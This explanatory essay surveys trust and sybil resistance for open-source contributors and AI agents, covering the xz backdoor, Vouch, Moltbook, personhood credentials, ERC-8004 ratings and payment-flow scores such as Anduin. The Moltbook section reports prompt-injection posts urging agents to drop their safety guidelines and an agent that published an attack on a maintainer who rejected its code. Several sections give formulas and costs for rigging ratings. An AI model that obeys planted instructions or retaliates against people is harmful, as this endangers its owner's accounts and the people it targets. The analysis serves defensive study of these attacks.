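The xz attack shows how an attacker can exploit a good reputation in open source. Starting in 2021, an attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to xz, a compression program that is part of most Linux systems. The program's maintainer eventually trusted Jia Tan to publish releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor that could have given the attacker control of servers around the world. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March after noticing that logins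 were taking slightly too long.

Commenters at LWN (2025) disagree about where the protection failed. One blames the power to publish releases, since people who built the program from its repository didn't get the vulnerability. Another replies that most of the attack was already in the repository, disguised as test data, with only one key piece missing, and that the overworked maintainer was working alone.

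A project using Vouch would have accepted Jia Tan, and that would have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. Hashimoto responds to this kind of deception by pointing out that a vouch doesn't let anyone merge code. But Jia Tan had long since gained the ability to publish releases, and a list of people who may ask for reviews doesn't protect against someone who can do that.

Reviewers might also become less careful with contributors on the list. On Hacker News, one programmer said he would never merge code just because somebody had vouched for its author. Another replied that the system exists to reduce the work of reviewing, so it either changes how reviewers behave, which creates a risk, or adds complexity without any benefit. But maintainers could also save time by ignoring strangers and still read the remaining requests as carefully as before. Whether they do depends on their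 habits, which the file can't control.

Pressure can wear down even a careful reviewer. 404 Media's *xz backdoor bullying in open source software is a massive security vulnerability* describes a contributor to F-Droid, an app store for free Android software, whose proposed search feature would have added a vulnerability. The contributor asked for months when the project would merge it, and became angry when the maintainers said they still had to review it. Several accounts with little history had likewise pressed xz's maintainer to accept more help. AI agents could supply any number of such accounts. Vouch could stop unknown accounts from opening issues on GitHub, but the complaints about xz arrived on a mailing list.

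The xz attacker spent years on one project. An agent working at Kai Gritun's pace would open more than 5,000 pull requests in two years, and its operator could wait to see which projects came to trust it.

### Newcomers, blocklists and reputation scores

The most common complaint on Hacker News was that newcomers would need a vouch before they could contribute, but would have to contribute before anyone would vouch for them. According to another commenter, Hashimoto replied that he would vouch for anyone who introduced themselves like a normal person. That answers the complaint for his own projects, but other maintainers may ask for more, and some newcomers find it hard to join a technical discussion before they have done any work.

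His reply also makes the filter weaker. An AI agent can write in seconds the kind of introduction that a shy student can manage. If a project asks for something harder to fake, it will turn away more agents but also more students.

One project that offers paid internships asks applicants to explain their patches on a call while sharing their screens. The calls have caught a couple of people who couldn't explain the code they had submitted. They test whether an applicant understands the work, which matters more here than who typed it, but each call takes a maintainer's time.

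Other commenters wanted to make contributing harder again by charging a dollar for each pull request, perhaps refunding it if the project accepted the code. Kai Gritun's operator would have had to pay $103 up front. Critics replied that people already spend hundreds of dollars on AI to improve their GitHub profiles, so the fee would be more likely to deter students than the people it was aimed at. A project that kept the money from rejected pull requests would also have a reason to reject good work.

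Denouncements could also shut out beginners, whose first attempts are often clumsy. One commenter with ten years' experience thought that some of his own early work might have earned him a denouncement. A denouncement made by one maintainer on a bad day could have shut him out of every project that copied it. Some commenters feared that maintainers would denounce people for their politics, or that denounced people who had lost work would sue. Others thought a project should be free to exclude anyone who stirred up arguments.

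Hashimoto leaves such decisions to each project, writing in the launch post, "I'm not the value police for the world". This is a good answer when a project acts only on its own list. It is less convincing when project C turns someone away because of a decision at project A that C's maintainers know nothing about. Denouncements also hurt honest people more than attackers, because a developer who has used the same name for ten years loses a great deal, while an attacker with many fake accounts can switch to another one.

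A vouched account is also worth stealing or buying. One commenter recalled a 2013 promotion in which the payment company Ripple gave some of its digital currency to developers whose GitHub accounts were at least a year old. The age rule was meant to stop people from creating hundreds of new accounts to claim more, but the commenter said it led criminals to break into thousands of old ones.

Vouch lists are public, so anyone can turn them into a score. In *Show HN*, rosslazer presented Vouchbook, which collects the lists from GitHub and adds up each person's vouches. Vouches from projects with more stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, count more. The next step was to let projects admit contributors automatically based on this score. A critic, chabad360, pointed out that someone could create a set of projects, buy stars for them and use them to vouch for their own accounts. A small fix to a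 famous project would also raise a person's score more than long service to an obscure one.

Chabad360 suggested a method like PageRank, and rosslazer liked the idea. But PageRank without seeds has the same weakness, as the EigenTrust example showed. Somebody would have to choose Vouchbook's seeds, a few projects that they had good reason to trust.

### Vouches with evidence, and GitHub's own controls

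Tangled, another code-hosting site, has its own version of vouching that records more of the reasons behind each decision. One of Tangled's developers explains in oppi.li's *2026-19* (2026) that when a user receives a pull request, the site suggests vouching for or denouncing the sender. The site then attaches a link to the request as evidence, which people in the user's circle can see when they make their own decisions.

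If A had vouched for Tomas this way, a maintainer at C could read his code and check whether it involved encryption. She could also see when two vouches cited the same pull request and avoid counting it twice. Several people on Hacker News wanted something similar from Vouch, and one argued that the reasons for a vouch mattered more than the vouch itself. Such evidence would not have exposed Kai Gritun, though, because its merged pull requests were genuine.

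GitHub has taken a simpler approach. A commenter writing as GitHub staff said on Hacker News that maintainers would soon be able to control access to pull requests, and Geerling reports that GitHub has since let projects turn them off entirely. Turning them off stops unwanted pull requests from both humans and AI agents, but it also removes the easiest way for a stranger to help.

There is little evidence so far of how well Vouch works. In mid-February, mitchellh reported that more projects were adopting it and that he was hearing of positive results, but he gave no figures. By 16 February, 3,024 people had starred it on GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms, which shows interest rather than use. When rosslazer launched Vouchbook, he said he had kept the scoring basic because so few projects had adopted Vouch. A proper test would compare the number of bad pull requests before and after a project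 adopted Vouch, and estimate how many good contributors saw the new rule and never introduced themselves.

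## Moltbook: tying each agent to a human owner

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw. Moltbook ties each agent to a human owner, so a reader unfamiliar with an agent can at least see who owns it.

The home page that Willison captured listed three steps for joining. The owner sends the agent a link to the site's instructions, the agent signs up and sends back a claim link, and the owner posts a tweet to prove ownership. Before posting, the agent must also solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites normally use to keep programs out. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model, then use a script to post as an agent.

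An agent's karma reflects other accounts' votes. A record published in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* shows an agent called KingMolt with 502,223 karma and 18 followers. Karma has no trust seed, so it is the kind of symmetric score that Cheng and Friedman proved sybils can always exploit.

### Who was on the site

Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered at the end of January that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. The database held records of 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner.

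That average probably overstates how many agents a typical owner ran. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli, who leads this research at Wiz, had his agent register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those accounts, the other owners averaged about 29 agents each. Agents also sign up before anyone claims them, so some may never have had an owner.

Most registered agents did very little. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found only 6,159 active agents in posts and comments from the first three and a half days. By 12 February, the site reported 2.6 million registered agents (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*). But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, counts about 185,000 active agents.

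Some of the activity came from people. Wiz found that anyone could post under an agent's name with a simple web request, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Until Moltbook fixed the database, outsiders could also take over agents' accounts and edit existing posts. Researchers who used data from those first days therefore can't be sure which posts the agents wrote.

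Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for signs of shared control among 27,269 agents over nine days. They found that 3,734 agents (13.7%) had similar names, posted at the same times or published identical text. In the largest operation, the same message appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Unrelated owners may produce these signs by copying a popular template, and a careful operator can avoid them by varying names and wording. Activity also peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that people were directing most of the agents. Agents running on schedules set by their owners could have produced the same pattern.

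### Spam, planted instructions and votes

In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. 10a Labs later found two spam campaigns that produced about 5,000 posts in a minute at their peak.

10a Labs also used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February. The model labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were in the "manipulative" category, which covers tactics such as emotional pressure and false authority. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this category. Only 1.48% of all posts were in the most serious category, which includes scams and attempts to steal passwords. This smaller figure is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts in that category by hand.

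Some posts contained planted instructions, written so that an agent reading them would treat them as commands. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that counted 506 such attempts in the site's first 72 hours, most by a single actor. These attempts also put owners at risk, because many of the agents could read their owners' email or run commands on their owners' computers.

Li and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Popularity is very unequal on human forums too, so this doesn't prove that anyone rigged the voting. The vote totals are more suspicious, because the highest-scoring post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the dataset. Accounts that never posted may have cast most of these votes, some accounts may have voted many times, or someone may have altered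 the totals while the database was open. Another popular post described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it.

Zhang and colleagues classified the four highest-scoring posts as attempts to manipulate agents, for example by urging them to break free of their safety guidelines. A new agent that chose what to read by karma would have started with these posts.

### What the owner's tweet establishes

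Suppose Hall Finder joins Moltbook and its operator claims it with a tweet. The tweet shows that whoever set up the agent controlled a particular account on X (formerly Twitter) at the time. A tweet from a well-known company's account is good evidence of Hall Finder's identity, but one from an account opened last week shows very little, because one person can have several accounts.

The tweet doesn't show that the owner is honest, that Hall Finder's posts are true or that it is allowed to ask anyone for a deposit. It also doesn't show who wrote the posts, which can be hard to determine for these agents even in principle. 10a Labs explains that owners write settings files describing an agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits. If the operator writes in the file that the library has the best hall in town, and Hall Finder writes a glowing review of it, the agent is expressing the operator's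 opinion in its own words.

An operator with 30 agents could put the same line in all their files. The agents would then write 30 different reviews and vote for one another's, and a reader might mistake one person's view for a consensus. Moltbook could make this harder by counting only one vote per owner, but the operator could get around that by claiming each agent from a different X account.

### One credential per person

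The main proposed remedy is to use personhood credentials to tie agents to verified people instead of to social media accounts. In 2024 a group of security researchers, cryptographers and policy experts proposed a version that hides the holder's identity. *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, by group member DiResta, describes how it would work.

An organisation called an issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then gives her one. To check, it might scan her iris, inspect her passport or ask existing members to vouch for her.

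She appears under a different pseudonym on each website, so that websites can't link her activities. A common way to do this uses a secret number stored on her phone:

pseudonym = H(secret, website)

H is a one-way function, so the phone can easily calculate the pseudonym from the secret, but nobody can work backwards from the pseudonym to the secret. If Nadia tries to join a site twice, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the site can detect the repeat. Two different sites see different pseudonyms and can't tell that both belong to her. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that the pseudonym comes from someone the issuer has verified and reveals nothing else.

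World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is probably the best-known issuer. It scans a person's iris with a device called an orb, turns the image into a code, checks that the code is new and issues a World ID. In March 2026 it released a test version of AgentKit, which lets World ID holders authorise AI agents to use their IDs. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that these agents can prove that a unique person is behind them without revealing who.

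Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how the search service gives each verified person some free searches. When an agent asks for one, Exa sends it a challenge, which the agent signs with the key to its digital wallet. Exa then looks up the wallet in a register called AgentBook to find an anonymous number for the person who authorised the agent. If that person has free searches left, the agent gets one. Agents authorised by the same person share one allowance.

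This may offer less privacy than the 2024 proposal. If several sites get the same number from AgentBook, they could compare records and link everything a person's agents do, even without knowing the person's name.

World opened AgentKit to more users in June. To demonstrate it, the company offered 500 hats that people's agents could order online, limited to one per verified person. According to Unchained, buyers in four countries claimed all 500, and having extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. This showed the limit worked as designed, but a hat gives people little reason to borrow someone else's credential.

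FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reports that in October World combined AgentKit with its app and its Zoom verification tool in a package for banks. World still has few users for a system meant to cover everyone. daily.dev's *World pitch* puts the number at 18 million when AgentKit launched, or about 0.2% of the world's population. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

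### Testing the limit

If Moltbook allowed one vote per verified person, the operator with 30 agents would have one vote, no matter how many honest accounts trusted those agents. This is an advantage over SybilLimit, where the attacker in the example who took over 1,000 people's AI assistants could get about 200,000 sybils accepted. With personhood credentials, that attacker would get at most 1,000 votes.

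This assumes that the issuer checks people properly. DiResta cites leaked audio from 2025 in which the founder of another issuer, Humanity Protocol, admitted that it had verified only about 1 million of its roughly 9 million IDs. Issuers that rely on vouching, such as BrightID, have a different problem. BrightID judges whether a user is unique by their connections in an anonymous social network, so an attacker who makes enough real friends may be able to get extra credentials.

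An attacker can also rent credentials from real people, and DiResta expects a market in them to emerge. If people will lend theirs for £5 a month, Hall Finder's operator, who had £1,000 a month in the SybilLimit example, could rent 200. The operator could otherwise create unlimited accounts, but 200 may still be enough to win a vote on a small forum. A lender can't use the same site as a separate person, and the site may ban her for what the operator did, but people who never planned to use the site won't mind.

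A limit on votes or accounts gives little protection against planted instructions, because a single post containing them can affect every agent that reads it. The credential would still help after the first offence, because the site could ban the person's pseudonym to keep out any new agents she authorised with the same credential.

DiResta describes a case where this would have helped. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him as weak and insecure. Its operator stayed hidden. If matplotlib had required a personhood credential, Shambaugh could have banned the operator from the project without knowing who it was. But he couldn't have sued the operator for damages or asked for an apology, because the credential is designed to conceal its holder's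 name. The credential also wouldn't have shown whether the agent or its operator wrote the post.

DiResta therefore wants agents to prove whom they act for and what that person has allowed them to do, as well as that a real person is behind them. This requires a record of who authorised each action. Nadia would need this proof before paying Hall Finder. She could learn from a World ID behind the account that a real person had authorised the agent, but not whether the hall was free or whether the library wanted a deposit.

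### Privacy and exclusion

The strongest privacy objections concern biometrics, because people can change a stolen password but not their irises. Regulators in several countries have investigated or suspended World over how it collects and stores its data. Early on, World also paid people in its own digital currency to sign up, including in developing countries, which raised doubts about whether those people understood the risks.

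Another worry is that an optional credential may gradually become compulsory. DiResta gives the example of the US Social Security number, which began in 1936 to track pension payments. The card was labeled as not for identification, but government agencies, banks and private companies came to use the number to identify people.

Personhood checks can also shut people out. Some people have no usable iris or fingerprint, others have no passport, and newcomers may have nobody to vouch for them. Failures of Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations.

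DiResta accepts these dangers but argues that doing nothing leaves ordinary people to protect themselves from scams. She would limit the harm by using pseudonyms that sites can't link, offering several ways to qualify, making lost credentials easy to replace, and leaving much of the internet open to unverified users. The public seems to agree that the checks should be limited. In a survey she ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use them for social media. That reluctance is a problem for forums like Moltbook, because a vote that counts only verified people will leave out most members if few sign up.

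Unlinkable pseudonyms are a good answer to the fear that sites will track people, but they don't protect iris data that an issuer stores badly. Offering several issuers makes the system fairer but weakens the limit on accounts per person. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, so each site would have to decide which issuers to accept. If a site accepts five, one person can get a credential from each and cast five votes, and the privacy protections prevent the site from noticing.

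## ERC-8004: a public registry where agents rate agents

When one AI agent hires another to translate a document or look up a price, their owners may never have heard of each other. ERC-8004 is a technical standard for recording who such agents are and how well they have done earlier jobs. The records are kept on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company controls them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and hire one another. They wanted stricter checks for tasks with more at stake, so that diagnosing an illness would require stronger checks than ordering a pizza.

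The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, at about the same time as Moltbook. A few days later it went live on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

### What the registries hold

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The number is a token that its owner can sell. Ratings attach to the number, so anyone who buys an agent with a good record gets the record too.

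The Reputation Registry stores the ratings. Each record contains the agent's identity, the reviewer's account, and a number with up to two labels for what it measures, such as "uptime" or "quality". It can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof that the reviewer paid for the work. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but the record stays visible and is marked as withdrawn. Anyone can reply to a rating.

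The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats and then repeat the job, or provide a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program. As of mid-May 2026, the registry was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and any account the owner has authorised to manage it. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the standard, required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live version dropped both rules. The permission rule would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but an agent could also have used it to turn away critics. The draft acknowledged that sybils could still inflate a fake agent's reputation.

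The registry has no official score. It can average an agent's ratings, but users must first list the reviewers to count. The score therefore depends on each user's point of view, which Cheng and Friedman proved is necessary for resisting sybils. But newcomers can't know which reviewers to list. The drafters expected others to build systems for rating the reviewers, but so far no one has.

### Four conditions for a useful score

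*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,300 ratings. Most of the agents seemed to be placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations.

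They then asked whether an agent's average rating could tell a stranger whether to trust it. For that, they argue, it must meet four conditions:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile ratings can't move the average wherever an attacker wants.
3. Each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the average costs more than an attacker could gain from it.

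The registry fails all four. It fails the first because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. Some rate out of 100, some rate out of 5, and others enter 1 for yes and 0 for no. On Base, 730 records give an agent's revenue, with values that run into the thousands. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. Those labelled "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or more, so some reviewers were clearly rating out of 5 and others out of 100.

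The second condition fails because the registry takes a plain average and accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with one rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000, which the registry would accept.

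Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this, but the attacker could still raise an average by adding ratings of 100. The number needed is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one.

Using the median rating instead of the average would also limit the damage from a single extreme value. An attacker would then have to post about as many ratings as the agent already has. At Base's prices, outnumbering 1,552 honest ratings would cost a little over $4.

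On the third condition, at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain include neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Some reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues looked for payments the reviewers had made. Many agents charge through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request automatically, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that x402 uses.

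As for the fourth condition, the median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. One top rating is enough to lift the median agent past 90, so this is also the median cost of faking a good reputation. Among agents on Base with x402 income that the researchers could trace, the median income was $0.70, or 259 times the median fee there.

### Who wrote the ratings

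Xiong and colleagues looked for sybils by tracing each reviewer's first funds to their source. Every new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows who sent an account its first funds. The researchers flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same source. If one account had funded reviewers on several blockchains, they put all of those reviewers in the same group.

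| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder suggests that one party controls the accounts but doesn't prove it, and Xiong and colleagues call their groups "candidate" campaigns. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's own account. The researchers left out money that came from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they describe no such exception for exchanges, so the percentages could be too high. They could also be too low, because an operator can avoid the test by funding each account from a different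 source.

The evidence is stronger for the largest groups. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Almost three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing after that. The funding test alone would have missed these accounts because the money came through a contract.

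These ratings did not always inflate scores. Among Ethereum agents that kept some ratings after the removal, the median score fell by 11 points, as we would expect if sybils had been inflating it. On BSC the median score rose by 9.1 points. Many groups seem to have gone through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores and labels. A company that automatically tested agents from several accounts would leave similar traces, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. But a reader who mistook its accounts for independent customers would still count one opinion many times.

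The optional proofs of payment don't help identify honest reviewers. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof and the same share of those with no evidence. The registry never checks the proof, so a reviewer can write anything in that field.

### Repairing the ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes, none of which they have tested. The first is a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide placeholders. The second is a fixed unit and range for each label. The third is to combine ratings more safely, using a median or an average that drops the extremes, and to limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

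The other three deal with sybils more directly. The first would require reviewers to point to a payment or task that the registry can verify, or would at least have the registry show how many ratings have such evidence. The second would make influence over a score cost more as the stakes rise, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers forfeit if they lose a dispute. The third would limit the influence of each group of accounts that share a funder or verified identity, and would ban any account in an owner's group from rating that owner's agents.

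The first three changes are easy to make and would make the numbers meaningful, but sybils could still outvote honest reviewers. The limit on groups would work until operators learned to fund each account separately. If they did this through a popular exchange, a filter that grouped accounts by funder would treat the exchange's honest customers as sybils too. A limit per verified person would be harder to avoid, but it would have the problems of personhood credentials, such as people renting theirs out.

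Proof of payment is weak evidence when an operator can pay itself, because a payment is costly to fake only if the money goes to someone else. Hall Finder's operator can send $100 from a sybil to Hall Finder, and the ledger will show a real payment even though the operator has lost only the fee.

### Anduin: trusting the customers of services you already use

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a score on that observation, developed at Circle, a company that runs payment systems for AI agents. Their method uses data on which services a buyer already pays, who else pays those services, and where else those customers spend their money, instead of ratings.

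Suppose Nadia's agent has paid a translation service $5. Omar's agent has paid the same service $8 and Hall Finder $9. Ruth's agent has paid the translation service $3 and Hall Finder $2. Nadia's agent has never used Hall Finder and is deciding whether to try it.

Anduin treats each payment total as the capacity of a link and calculates the maximum flow from Nadia's agent to Hall Finder. Both routes start with the $5 link from Nadia's agent to the translation service. From there, the path through Omar's agent has links of $8 and $9 and can carry up to 8. The path through Ruth's agent has links of $3 and $2 and can carry up to 2. Hall Finder scores 5 because only 5 can leave Nadia's agent.

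This score has a practical drawback. Any other service that is popular with the translation service's customers would probably score 5 as well, and Nadia's agent couldn't choose between them. Ramji and colleagues therefore propose two looser versions:

- **Summed flow** gives each fellow customer a separate copy of Nadia's link. Omar's agent can then contribute 5 and Ruth's can contribute 2, for a score of 7.
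- **Amplified flow** multiplies Nadia's link by the number of fellow customers who have also paid the new service. With two of them, her link can carry 10, and Hall Finder scores 8 + 2 = 10.

Suppose no honest agent has ever paid Hall Finder, and its operator creates a thousand sybil buyers that each pay it $100. These payments don't raise Hall Finder's score, because no route connects the sybils to Nadia's agent. To create one, the sybils have to pay the translation service, and the operator doesn't get that money back.

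The main theorem is that if an attacker pays a total of m dollars to services it doesn't control, its own service can score at most m under any of the three methods, no matter how many sybils it creates. The proof uses a cut, as in Advogato. Everything that reaches the attacker's service has to cross the sybils' payments to services that the buyer knows, and those payments add up to no more than m. Under plain maximum flow, the score also can't exceed what the buyer has spent on known services, which is $5 here.

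The theorem assumes the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses. Suppose instead that Nadia's agent once paid $1 to a service that Hall Finder's operator secretly owns. The operator has a thousand sybils pay $1 each to that service and $1 each to Hall Finder. It gets all the money back except about $34 in fees, at the 1.7 cents per transaction that Ramji and colleagues assume. The looser scores, summed and amplified, each rise by 1,000. Plain maximum flow rises by at most 1, because Nadia's link carries only $1. An attacker could therefore gain a lot by first selling something cheap and useful to many buyers.

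The proof also assumes that no honest agent has paid the attacker's service. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect genuine service. But an honest agent can be cheated without knowing it, and its payment is then an attack edge. If Omar's agent paid Hall Finder $9 and received a false answer, the payment would still raise Hall Finder's score.

Two other gaps can make an attack cheaper. The operator gets translations for what it pays the translation service, so if it needed them anyway, the attack costs it nothing extra. The theorem also limits each service's score separately, so the same sybils can pay ten copies of Hall Finder and get every copy the full score for little more than the extra fees.

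### How Anduin performed on real payments

Ramji and colleagues tested these scores on 66 million x402 payments from 157 days between March and August 2026. The payments came from 162,882 buyers on 16 blockchains and totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. For each buyer in the test, they used 90 days of payments to rank the services the buyer had not yet tried (381 on average), then checked which one the buyer paid next.

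The researchers compared Anduin with three simpler methods. A usage count ranks services by how many buyers have paid them. Collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought", counts only buyers who have paid at least one of the same services as the customer. The third method adds up how much those buyers have spent on each service. The researchers also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to get a new service ranked first, or in the top ten, for every buyer in the test.

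| Method | Buyers whose next service ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

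The amplified score reached 23.6% when the researchers used the logarithm of each payment total, which keeps one large purchase from dominating. That is far better than the usage count but about the same as collaborative filtering. Anduin's advantage over collaborative filtering is security. Taking first place for all the buyers costs an attacker 20% of what they had spent in the 90 days, compared with 0.9% for collaborative filtering. A ranking by fellow customers' spending costs only two cents to manipulate, because an attacker can pay its own service a large sum and lose only the fee.

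The amplified score's advantage is smaller against less ambitious attacks. A place in the top ten costs $1,145 under the amplified score and $848 under a usage count. An attacker can also choose which buyers to target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place on that buyer's list costs $291. If the buyer kept spending at the same rate, the attacker would recover the $291 by capturing 2.3% of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days.

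The test also covers few buyers. Of the 136,646 who had made payments in the 90 days, only 813 went on in the next month to pay an established service that was new to them. A buyer with no history gets no scores, and a new service gets none until somebody else's agent tries it.

Ramji and colleagues prefer payments partly because they believe ratings are scarce, reporting fewer than 4,000 on ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues counted about 155,300. The higher count doesn't undermine the argument for payments, because reviewers outside the flagged groups wrote only about 12,000 of those ratings.

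### Limiting losses, topics and delegates

Anduin recommends services but doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose on a bad recommendation. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) is designed to limit that loss. Each trust link has a capacity in money, and a payment goes through only if the routes from buyer to seller have enough capacity to cover it. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer reports back. A good report releases the capacity and adds a direct link worth the amount paid, while a bad report destroys the capacity.

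At any moment, honest agents can therefore lose no more than the total capacity of their links to the attacker's agents. If two honest agents each extend $10 to agents that Hall Finder's operator controls, honest buyers have at most $20 at risk in total, even if the operator adds 10,000 sybils. Ten copies of Hall Finder would have to share that $20, which solves the problem that Anduin leaves unsolved.

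Malicious buyers could also destroy honest agents' capacity by filing false complaints, but AgentValve limits the capacity they can destroy to a fixed multiple of what they have paid honest sellers.

The system depends on seeds that everyone assumes to be honest, and an attacker can still build up capacity by doing good work before cheating, as Jia Tan did with xz. It is also expensive for small purchases, because approving a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents and the median x402 payment is one cent.

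*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) addresses Jøsang's problem of purpose. It works like PageRank but gives each agent a separate reputation for each subject, so praise for an agent's medical answers does little for its standing in finance. The paper also sets an upper limit on the total reputation of a cluster of fake agents, based on the reputation they start with and any they bring from elsewhere. The limit can hold only if no outside agent passes reputation into the cluster, so it covers only sybils without attack edges. In tests with 50 agents, attacks reduced the share of suitable agents among the top five results by at most four percentage points. In the most damaging attack, fake medical agents targeted other medical agents, a case where separating reputation by subject doesn't help.

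In TrustChain, both parties to a transaction sign a record of it. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), a draft that no standards body has adopted, proposes scoring accounts based on the maximum flow to them from a set of seeds. An account that no flow can reach scores zero, however long and orderly its records are. To stop an agent from multiplying its reputation by delegating, the draft divides its score among its delegates, so if there are four, each gets a quarter. Like EigenTrust, the method needs seeds to resist sybils. It also doesn't limit how many sybils can score well, a weakness it shares with other flow scores calculated one account at a time.

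### What a payment says about the answer

These methods make manipulation more expensive. Fabricating a reputation that costs a fraction of a cent on ERC-8004 would cost hundreds or thousands of dollars under Anduin. The higher cost improves the evidence on one point, whether other agents have really used the service.

A payment is weaker evidence that the buyer was satisfied, because with x402 the buyer pays when it sends its request, before it has seen the answer. Just over half of the buyer–service pairs in Anduin's data involved only one payment, and some of those buyers may have left because the service was bad. Repeat payments are better evidence of satisfaction. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a service, the amplified score put the right service first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. An attacker can't inflate this count quickly either, because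 it rises by at most one a day for each buyer–service pair.

Customers may keep paying for a service whose information is wrong. Suppose forty agents pay Hall Finder a cent each week to find rooms, and most of their owners never book the rooms it suggests. Its information about the library is out of date, but nobody notices, so the payments continue. Anduin would correctly predict that Nadia's agent will want to use Hall Finder too. The Epinions tests had the same limitation, because they judged algorithms by how well they predicted whom people would trust.

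Forty customers who each risked a cent have given Nadia no reason to risk a £200 deposit, but a ranking doesn't distinguish between those amounts. AgentValve takes the amount into account, so it would refuse a £200 payment to Hall Finder if the routes there from Nadia's agent could carry only a few pounds. It would be right to refuse, even though it would have no information about the hall.

The Validation Registry comes closest to testing whether Hall Finder's answer is true, but a validator that repeated Hall Finder's search would read the same outdated web page and approve the same mistake. To catch the mistake, a validator would have to ask the library.

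## Experiments on agents that repeat one another's reports

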